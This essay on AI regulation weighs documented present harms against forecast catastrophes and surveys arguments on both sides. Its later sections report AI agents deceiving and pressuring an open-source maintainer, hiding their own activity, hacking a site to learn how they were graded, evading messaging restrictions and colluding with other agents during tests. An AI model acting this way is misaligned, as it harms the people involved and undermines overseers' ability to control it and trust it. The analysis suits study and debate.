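In November, Anthropic voluntarily did something close to what it had resisted in June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

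The pause hurts Anthropic, whose American competitors are, by Amodei's estimate, rarely more than a few months behind. Anthropic can end it at any time, and no competitor has to join it. Existing models stay on sale, so ordinary users lose little at first, but they will fall further behind vetted users for as long as Anthropic offers its newer models only to vetted users.

Amodei wants Congress to turn such steps into law. He proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside companies, and limits on how fast the most advanced AI develops, including limits on AI systems that improve their own successors. The rules would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which would remove much of the commercial cost of Anthropic's caution. The company therefore has an interest in the proposals, though that doesn't make them wrong.

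### Restricting the findings

By December, companies and officials were restricting information as well as models. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies disclosed this on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to reveal and when. They restricted access to the findings, did not name the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods.

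The case for secrecy is much stronger here than it was for the June ban. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so no single company can issue a repair. Everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them, mostly with post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the American standards for it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own systems in the first half of 2027, though completion was previously several years away. Publishing details of the weaknesses before other users had caught up would expose those users to attack.

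Secrecy also makes the replacement harder to plan. A bank with thousands of systems cannot fix the most vulnerable ones first without knowing which algorithms are weak. Independent cryptographers cannot check how serious the problem is. Leicht's worry about intelligence agencies with early knowledge of flaws applies here too, although the NSA publicly urged everyone to move to the new standards.

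The official warnings did little to help the bank judge the urgency. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, it and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be accurate if attackers still need time to find the same weaknesses, but only the people with access to the findings can judge how long that will take.

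## Which AI harms are documented, and which are still forecasts?

AI harms differ in more than timing, though people often divide them into present and future ones. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that researchers who spoke of "near-term" and "long-term" issues were mixing four dimensions: how advanced the AI system is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they are. The first two both concern time, so a regulator can treat them as one question. Reversibility, which the paper mentions only in passing, deserves a separate question, because a government can learn only from mistakes it survives. A regulator can then ask four questions about any harm: when it occurs, how certain it is, how large it is and whether anyone can undo it.

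When people confuse these questions, they argue past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni pointed to a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. The researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superhuman AI would arrive soon.

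| Harm | When? | How certain? | How large? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False accusations of benefit fraud** | Already, in the Netherlands | Official inquiries confirmed it | Tens of thousands of families | Debts yes, lost years no |
| **Sexual deepfakes** | Now | Certain to be happening, total unknown | Severe for each victim, with very many victims | Websites can delete images, but copies survive |
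| **AI-assisted cyberattacks** | Now | Certain to be happening, AI's share of the damage unknown | Usually one organisation, potentially a national system | Systems mostly yes, stolen data no |
| **Pandemic from a pathogen engineered with AI** | Not yet | Models have relevant skills, but the likelihood is disputed | Potentially millions of deaths | No |
| **Loss of human control over AI** | Not yet | Laboratory behaviour and theory, with the likelihood disputed | Up to human extinction | Possibly never |

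Some present harms may be harder to reverse than some future ones. Nobody can fully undo the harm that sexual deepfakes already cause, while engineers might repair the damage from a future AI-assisted attack on a power grid within days.

### Four harms on the record

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It made many of them repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over mistakes as small as a missing signature. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, a figure that later grew. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later.

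From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch Data Protection Authority judged this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for misusing nationality data. But the model only helped to choose whom officials investigated, and the accusations had begun years before it was introduced. The harsh repayment rule came from how officials and judges interpreted the law, so a fair model would have spread the harm more evenly without reducing it.

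Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, after relying on a false lead from facial recognition software. The software had matched a blurry security image to his old driving licence photo. A security contractor then picked him out of a set of photographs, although she had seen the theft only on video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone. Detroit's police chief had estimated in 2020 that the software alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time, so the department knew it needed other evidence.

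Some well-known cases described as AI discrimination involve hardly any AI. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, had programmed its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, a rule simple enough to apply in a spreadsheet. The software turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in 2020, according to the commission. One of them discovered the rule by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview.

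The Attorney General of Massachusetts alleged that the student lender Earnest used an underwriting model that considered the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. No one had programmed the model to consider race, so an applicant could not have exposed the problem by changing one answer on a form. iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 in 2023 and Earnest for $2.5 million in 2025, so no court ruled on the allegations in either case.

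In the winter of 2025–26, the social network X's chatbot Grok made sexual images at users' request. Users could post a request under a woman's photograph and receive a version in which she wore a bikini or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images and estimated that it had produced about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate included pictures of people in swimwear and did not establish how many pictures altered photographs of real people. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations, and X announced that it had stopped Grok from undressing real people. X could restrict Grok because the chatbot ran on its owner's servers, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* links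 many incidents of misuse to open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers.

These cases show that harms exist but not how common they are. Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI for fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are scarce. The best-known count of AI incidents, in the Stanford AI Index, rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which cites these figures, regards them as severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and laws require them to report only serious cases. That is probably right about the total, but the growth rate is less reliable because journalists pay much more attention to AI than they did in 2023.

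### What supports the forecasts

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts the risks of advanced AI into five areas. It reports that three of them (crime, false information and failures in critical systems) have already caused considerable harm, but that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. It puts catastrophic and existential risks in one category with no numerical threshold. By contrast, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harm to roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, from which humanity could still recover.

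There is much better evidence about how much harm an engineered pathogen could do than about how likely that harm is. Grey and Segerie cite the natural influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50–100 million people. Evidence about what AI adds to the risk comes from capability tests, such as the one on which OpenAI's o3 beat most virologists. These tests show that a model could help with one step of an attack, but not that an attacker would complete the others.

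In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals illustrated the gap between designing a chemical weapon and producing one. They changed a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and in under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them, and the model did not help with obtaining ingredients or handling them safely. There is a similar gap between designing a pathogen and causing an outbreak.

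According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This uncertainty is a sensible reason for caution, but it is weak evidence that the models will provide such help.

The forecast that humans could lose control of AI began as theory. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sets out its two usual premises. One is that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, good or bad. The other is that systems with very different goals would still find some of the same steps useful, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. A powerful system might therefore harm people without malice, because they interfered with its goal. These premises make the danger conceivable, but they do not establish whether the training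 methods companies use would produce such a system.

Laboratory experiments test a small part of that question. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations on models from six developers, including its own, and found cases in which a model acting on its own worked against the people it served. The researchers were looking for bad behaviour and built situations likely to provoke it, so the results show that models can behave this way but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a model that behaves well in the laboratory may behave worse outside it.

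Developers combine such results into a judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed, partly because earlier models have not shown it and partly because the company's own tests found none. The report also concedes that the models might be better at covert action, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Its conclusion is a company's reasoned expert judgement about its own product. Outside expert opinion does not settle the matter either, because estimates of the chance of disaster differ enormously.

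The case that AI could lead to extreme concentration of power rests mostly on history and theory. Grey and Segerie count a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a study cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. So far, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and those people sometimes refuse. If AI systems could do their work and obeyed one person, that check would disappear. Plenty of coups have failed for lack of cooperation, which is good evidence that the check is real. The claim that AI could remove it depends on systems that do not exist yet, and it cannot be tested by experiment.

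### How a forecast becomes a record

AI-assisted hacking has gone from a forecast to a documented harm within a few years. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues noted that there was no known case of criminals using an open model to automate the search for software flaws. The ability to find flaws was demonstrated before attacks were documented. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few.

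According to *The Watchtower Imperative*, the security company CrowdStrike recorded an 89% rise in a year in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". The figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, so it may include some in which a chatbot only corrected the spelling of an email. Nobody has yet measured how much of the damage would not have happened without AI, so AI's contribution to a documented harm can still be a guess.

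Part of a different forecast came true in the July 2026 test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, to test the models at their most capable. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

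In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to press a real maintainer to accept the code. After someone publicly questioned the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and some later agents used the accounts it had left. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through the anonymity network Tor. They stopped the runs within an hour and found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

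AISI's own mistakes explain part of this. In some runs, a faulty instruction made the challenge look impossible to solve by legitimate means, and the agents had not been explicitly told to leave outsiders alone. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where the instructions were sound.

A more charitable explanation is that the model thought its victims were characters in the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the situation. Mythos 5's written reasoning often concluded that the people were simulated, but for reasons that did not support that conclusion. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but less prominent results. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat such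 conduct as evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes everything as a game.

The July test documented a precursor to loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. AISI regained control in an hour, so the test did not meet that definition. But the model did deceive real people because deception served its task, a step in the theory that had until then appeared mostly in arguments and simulations. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", but cautioned that it could not tell how likely it was elsewhere.

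Similar cases came to light at other organisations the same year. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, while their instructions described a closed simulation. The first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents, and a wider search of 481 million found no more of similar severity. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites news reports of break-ins by Google's and Meta's models. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were treating different failures as the same. He said OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, while Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the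 internet by accident and AISI had done so on purpose. He thought the shared fault was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

All of these were tests, with safeguards off in at least the Anthropic and AISI cases. A smaller incident happened outside testing. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, the agent published an article attacking him personally. Anthropic describes this as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind. The damage was slight, but it affected a member of the public who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

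### When present harms add up

Most writing on existential risk describes a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission does little but their combined effect may be irreversible. On this view, some of the harms classified as present are early stages of a future catastrophe.

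She illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and governments respond to unrest with more surveillance. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but they make each other worse. People who distrust all evidence find it harder to agree on a response to unemployment, and governments watch angry citizens more closely, which makes those citizens angrier.

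This is a thought experiment and does not estimate how likely such a collapse is. It depends on damage building up faster than societies repair it, and the Dutch scandal provides evidence both for and against that. The scandal led to an inquiry, a fine and the government's resignation, which is how a resilient country corrects itself, but many families lost their savings and their trust in the state. The comparison with the climate is also limited, because scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the atmosphere but have no instrument for measuring how close a democracy is to collapse. Kasirzadeh leaves setting such thresholds to other work, and without a threshold, almost any present harm could qualify as a contribution to extinction. The hypothesis is most useful for identifying harms that weaken a society's ability to recover, such as the loss of any shared way to check what is true. A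 mistaken arrest is serious for the person arrested, but it weakens that ability only if it is part of a pattern.

Some researchers prefer to leave forecasts out. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Ashoka University and the EkStep Foundation, classifies AI risks in India into 37 types, based on reported cases mainly from education and lending. The paper, which is not government policy, excludes catastrophic risks that remain "speculative" in India's current use of AI, though it says they merit serious inquiry. This keeps attention on harms that foreign lists tend to miss, such as credit models that judge whether borrowers are trustworthy by the financial habits of upper-caste city dwellers.

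The principle is hard to apply consistently. Aggarwal and colleagues still list models that could give instructions for making harmful biological compounds, and some of their lending examples seem hypothetical, such as foreign hackers who pose as a data supplier and slip false loan records into a lending model's training data. They exclude economy-wide job losses and the slow decline of people's ability to think for themselves, the kind of gradual damage Kasirzadeh's hypothesis describes. An Indian regulator could use the list to decide which lending software to inspect first, but should not assume that a risk missing from it is small.

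## What is the case for regulating present harms first?

Some people who want regulators to start with present harms think an AI catastrophe is imaginary. Others think it could happen but should get attention later, or less of it. Only the second group has to explain why a small chance of an enormous loss should not come first. Four arguments for their position concern what regulators can know, what they owe to people whom AI is already harming, who gains from warnings of catastrophe, and how governments learn to regulate.

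### Denying the risk or ranking it lower

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, first published in 2023, that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". They compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give a stock answer to any question, and said the models could not reason. Their claim about reasoning now looks wrong. Claude Mythos Preview found software flaws that people had missed for decades, which it could not have copied from its training data.

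Most of the other well-known defenders of this position rank catastrophe lower without denying it. They include four AI researchers, one of them a Google vice president, who wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* for *Noema* magazine (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023). Brookings, a Washington think tank, takes a similar view in *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). So do three members of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), and Narayanan and Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

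| | View of catastrophic risk | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hanna and Bender** | Imaginary | Disregard it |
| **Richards and colleagues** | Extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, but misused or faulty AI could kill millions | Fund some research without making extinction a global priority |
| **Brookings** | Real but remote | Deal with urgent harms first and continue research on alignment |
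| **Loi and colleagues** | Serious, but too uncertain to put into a calculation | Protect rights now and add guardrails for an uncertain future |
| **Narayanan and Kapoor** | Bioweapons are a real risk, while catastrophic misalignment is speculative | Gather evidence and build resilience |

The 2023 *Nature* editorial is harder to classify. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes its closing lines, which call "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Those lines criticize how people discuss the risk without taking a position on how large it is.

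Brookings ranked present harms first mainly on the assumptions that progress in AI had slowed and that no evidence showed AI agents coming close to the research ability of an ordinary human technician. Those assumptions no longer hold. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, as Narayanan acknowledges in an online note, and AI developers are giving it more of their research. Brookings could still be right to put present harms first, but it is no longer safe to justify that order by assuming there is still plenty of time.

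### Knowing whether a rule works

The argument from knowledge is that regulators make mistakes, so those with limited staff should begin with harms where they can tell whether a rule has worked. If a harm is already happening, they can count cases before and after introducing the rule. Rules for AI systems that nobody has built may restrict the wrong thing, and nobody will find out until the systems exist.

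Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been identifying sepsis that doctors were already treating. Researchers with access to patient records could compare the tool's warnings with the patients who fell ill.

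Nobody can make that comparison for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, such as car insurers' crash data, or a precise model, such as one of a poker game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Loi and colleagues add that expert surveys collect personal judgements, and that averaging these makes them look like measurements.

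Rules based on such forecasts can also interfere with other rules. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing open models and training data. These limits might help stop an autonomous AI from escaping human control, but they would make it harder to inspect AI systems or prevent monopolies. According to a review in the law journal Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts do not extend to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

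However, some present harms are hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that research on the harm from social media algorithms remains inconclusive after years of work. In New York, the count of published bias audits did not show how many employers were breaking the law. The argument is therefore stronger for the present harms that are well documented.

A more serious objection is that people can learn from a disaster only if they survive it. Price and Connelly propose, as a rule of thumb, that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments follow this rule when they test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one patient with a serious heart problem does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

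Price and Connelly also recall the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. NASA could have postponed the launch without settling that disagreement. But a short postponement would have meant giving up little, whereas restricting AI can mean giving up a great deal. The engineers had also designed the part they were worried about, while, as Price and Connelly accept, the experts who warn about AI are less directly connected to the future system they fear.

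Defenders of the knowledge argument reply that a catastrophe would give warning. Richards and colleagues describe "checkpoints" along the way: before an AI could do without people, it would need automated mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping, which would take years to build in plain view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off long before they let it run a factory.

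This reply addresses concerns about loss of control better than concerns about weapons. Someone planning to release a pathogen does not need an automated economy or an employer's trust. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology.

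Even for loss of control, the reply depends on a model behaving the same way when the stakes rise. That assumption has become less reliable as models have improved at recognising tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. They may be right, but a regulator would have to check that engineering before anyone was hurt. The knowledge argument is therefore convincing for harms a society can recover from, but for other harms it is a reason to measure warning signs early.

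### Rights and large numbers

The argument from justice has three premises:

1. People have rights, such as equal treatment and freedom from wrongful arrest, that the state must protect.
2. The use of AI violates those rights now, and the victims are identifiable people, many of them already disadvantaged.
3. A state may not leave those violations in place because it could produce a larger expected benefit elsewhere.

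Few people dispute the first premise, and the Dutch and Detroit cases support the second. Hanna and Bender also cite discrimination in housing and health care, management software that enables wage theft, and contractors' exposure to disturbing material, which they label so that AI systems learn not to produce it. Mittelstadt and Wachter conclude in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that a focus on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people AI is affecting today.

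The third premise is meant to block calculations in which tiny reductions in extinction risk outweigh work on present harms. Suppose a research programme would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, it would save 8,000 lives on average. Loi and colleagues define longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions, and some of its supporters also count everyone who might ever live. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, ridicule one such figure, 10⁵⁸ people. With that many lives at stake, reducing the risk by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save a billion billion lives on average, far more than any audit of hiring software could.

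Loi and colleagues reject the method itself because, on the rights-based view they defend, a benefit to one group cannot simply outweigh a violation of another's basic rights, however large the group. Richards and colleagues compare the calculation to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the calculation gives the same answer whatever the evidence.

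However, the case for preventing catastrophe doesn't depend on 10⁵⁸ future people. An engineered pandemic in 2030 would mostly kill people who are alive today, and they have as strong a claim to protection as someone the police might wrongly arrest. Loi and colleagues also accept that future people matter. Price and Connelly point out that exposing people to danger can itself be a wrong. Their example is reckless driving, which is a crime even if the driver hits nobody. A developer that carelessly released a dangerous model might likewise wrong the public before anyone used the model to do harm.

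Disadvantaged groups might also suffer most in a catastrophe, unless it killed everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals and small government agencies among the institutions least prepared for AI-assisted attacks, and people who cannot pay for private alternatives depend most on these institutions. This inference is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

A defender of the justice argument can answer by distinguishing harm a state does from harm it prevents. If a tax authority discriminates against foreigners, it can stop without taking inspectors away from testing AI models, and no benefit elsewhere excuses it for continuing. But stopping a private employer from discriminating does take inspectors. If the same money could pay people to test whether a model helps to make pathogens, two groups have a claim on it. The state then has to compare how serious and how likely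 the two harms are, which the third premise was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument is therefore decisive against violations by the state itself. It also rules out ignoring private violations, but it does not settle how to divide new inspectors between the two tasks.

### Who gains from the warnings

The third argument is that a regulator should not take its priorities from the businesses it regulates, because rules should come from the public and its representatives. AI companies that warn of catastrophe can gain from doing so, because the warnings make their products look powerful and their engineers look like the only people able to control them.

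In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in 1953 to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful. The tobacco executives decided to ask for more research, while AI executives, he argues, draw attention to future threats. Several AI executives backed the March 2023 call for a halt, but none kept to it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and praised the American companies' voluntary rules. Some months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken the AI Act. The order of events does not prove that one caused the other. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that companies saw the message working and carried on.

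Other critics point to different rewards. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* reported in 2023 that Sam Altman had suggested government licences for trusted AI developers. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, called licences "kinda moat", meaning a barrier that would keep out smaller competitors. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that warnings from insiders are a way of demanding investment. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan objects to the idea that only the makers of superintelligence can protect humanity from it.

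But a speaker's interest does not show that a claim is false. Price and Connelly advise decision-makers to ignore attacks on a messenger's motives unless they bear on the messenger's credibility. If a motive were enough to refute an argument, arguments on the other side would fail too, because companies also have interests there. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-interested companies were among the opponents of an AI safety bill in California in 2024. A Google executive co-wrote the *Noema* essay playing down extinction, and Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor, though it says the money had no influence.

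Some warnings are also awkward for the company. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. No company statement could count against Seymour's theory if he treated both confidence and admissions of failure as advertising. He might do so here by arguing that a machine that could end the world must be worth a lot of money.

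The argument from interest is more useful for deciding how to regulate than for judging how large the risk is. A regulator that suspects a company of exaggerating should get its evidence from someone else and not let the company set the thresholds. The same applies to a company that says its product is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about legitimacy that does not depend on anyone's motives. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They developed the point in 2026, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan name three signs that an intervention is extraordinary:

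- It responds to an anticipated harm, not one that has already occurred.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The June 2026 ban on Anthropic's models arguably showed all three. Officials feared attacks that had not happened, they restricted a developer and its customers instead of attackers, and they acted by letter within an afternoon. New York City's law on hiring software shows none of them, because it addresses a kind of discrimination that researchers had documented, places duties on the employers that use the software, and went through the ordinary legislative process.

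Kapoor and Narayanan argue that each additional sign of the three raises the standard of justification, but they do not treat the signs as a prohibition. Applied strictly, the principle would rule out too much, since governments license nuclear power stations even though reasonable people disagree about the danger. A government with good evidence of an unprecedented danger could still act, but it would have to show the public that evidence, which the US government failed to do in June.

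### Practice on today's cases

According to the argument from foundations, learning to regulate the AI systems already in use would better prepare a state for more dangerous ones. In an AI catastrophe, it would need expert staff, legal powers and public trust, which governments mostly acquire through ordinary cases. Car safety is an example. In the early decades of motoring, few people thought it was the manufacturer's responsibility, and Narayanan and Kapoor observe that today's standards took more than a century to develop.

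Loi and colleagues describe a scenario close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which rights violations leave a democracy too weak to cooperate against a larger threat. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as one caused by a misaligned AI, but accept that they would need empirical research to show how much forecasters neglect it. Brauner and Chan, who take the risk of extinction seriously, also argue that work on current problems could help prevent it. Brookings expects technical research on today's misaligned models to provide clues about more capable ones.

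However, the skills regulators gain from addressing present harms may not transfer to future ones, even after years of practice. An auditor of hiring software compares how often it selects applicants from different groups, mostly using an employer's records. Testing whether a frontier model could help to make a virus requires biologists, machine-learning engineers, secure computers and access to a model that may not be on sale yet. Legal powers differ too, since a city that can fine an employer has no power to inspect a developer's laboratory.

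Regulating present harms does not always prepare regulators for harder problems. New York City, for example, enforced its hiring-software law only weakly. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government struggles with ordinary policymaking after decades of accumulating procedures and opportunities to block decisions. They conclude that it should get better at this, but someone more worried about catastrophe could reasonably conclude that it will not improve in time.

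Supporters can answer that some regulatory capacity applies to many kinds of harm, even though an auditor's skills do not. Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents. These would be useful whether the next incident involved a hospital's software or a model that resisted control. But this reply shifts the argument towards favouring any work that builds broadly useful capacity, and testing frontier models could build some of it as well as auditing employers could.

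The case for regulating present harms first also depends on how quickly AI advances. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give governments time to build institutions gradually. If dangerous abilities arrive within a few years, a government that is still learning from regulating hiring software will not be ready for them.

### Responses to the incidents of 2026

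The incidents of 2026 have most weakened the position of those who deny future harms outright. During the British tests, agents attacked real people. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation. The agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Others exchanged messages through an old wiki, despite restrictions on doing so.

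Bender and Hanna have not changed their view. In May, before most of these incidents came to light, they discussed a panel on existential risk hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Bender described AI agents as "synthetic text extruding machines" connected to other software. Hanna objected that talk of autonomous AI hides the people who decide to connect it to critical systems. In September, after Coxon's warning, they and a colleague published *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a reading list for anxious readers (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026). It quotes their book's claim that people who fear AI and people who promote it both believe powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

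Hanna's point about responsibility fits the British incident quite well, because AISI's staff had connected the agents to the internet. But nobody told an agent to deceive a maintainer. A regulator therefore needs to know both who connected a model and what the model is likely to do once connected.

Other writers on the left disagreed with one another. David Futrelle argued that the incidents called for fear and aggressive regulation (Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*), two days before Seymour dismissed the warnings as salesmanship. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took a position between them, accepting that AI already does harm and poses many real risks but rejecting the idea that it would kill everyone by 2030 (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). In November the writer Dan Williams concluded that nobody could dismiss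 the belief in imminent superintelligence as the work of charlatans (Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*).

Kapoor and Narayanan still call AI a normal technology, but they have given more attention to losing control of it. In their essay on the incidents, which is more than 13,000 words long, they look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and people who work on AI safety. In his note, Narayanan goes further and suggests that regulation target a closed loop in which AI systems improve their successors without human involvement. He thinks people can stay in control as long as they oversee enough of the process, and that a closed loop could end that oversight. He was commenting on a chart from Anthropic in which the highest level of automation was still at zero, so such a rule would apply to something that has not happened yet.

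## What is the case for regulating possible catastrophes first?

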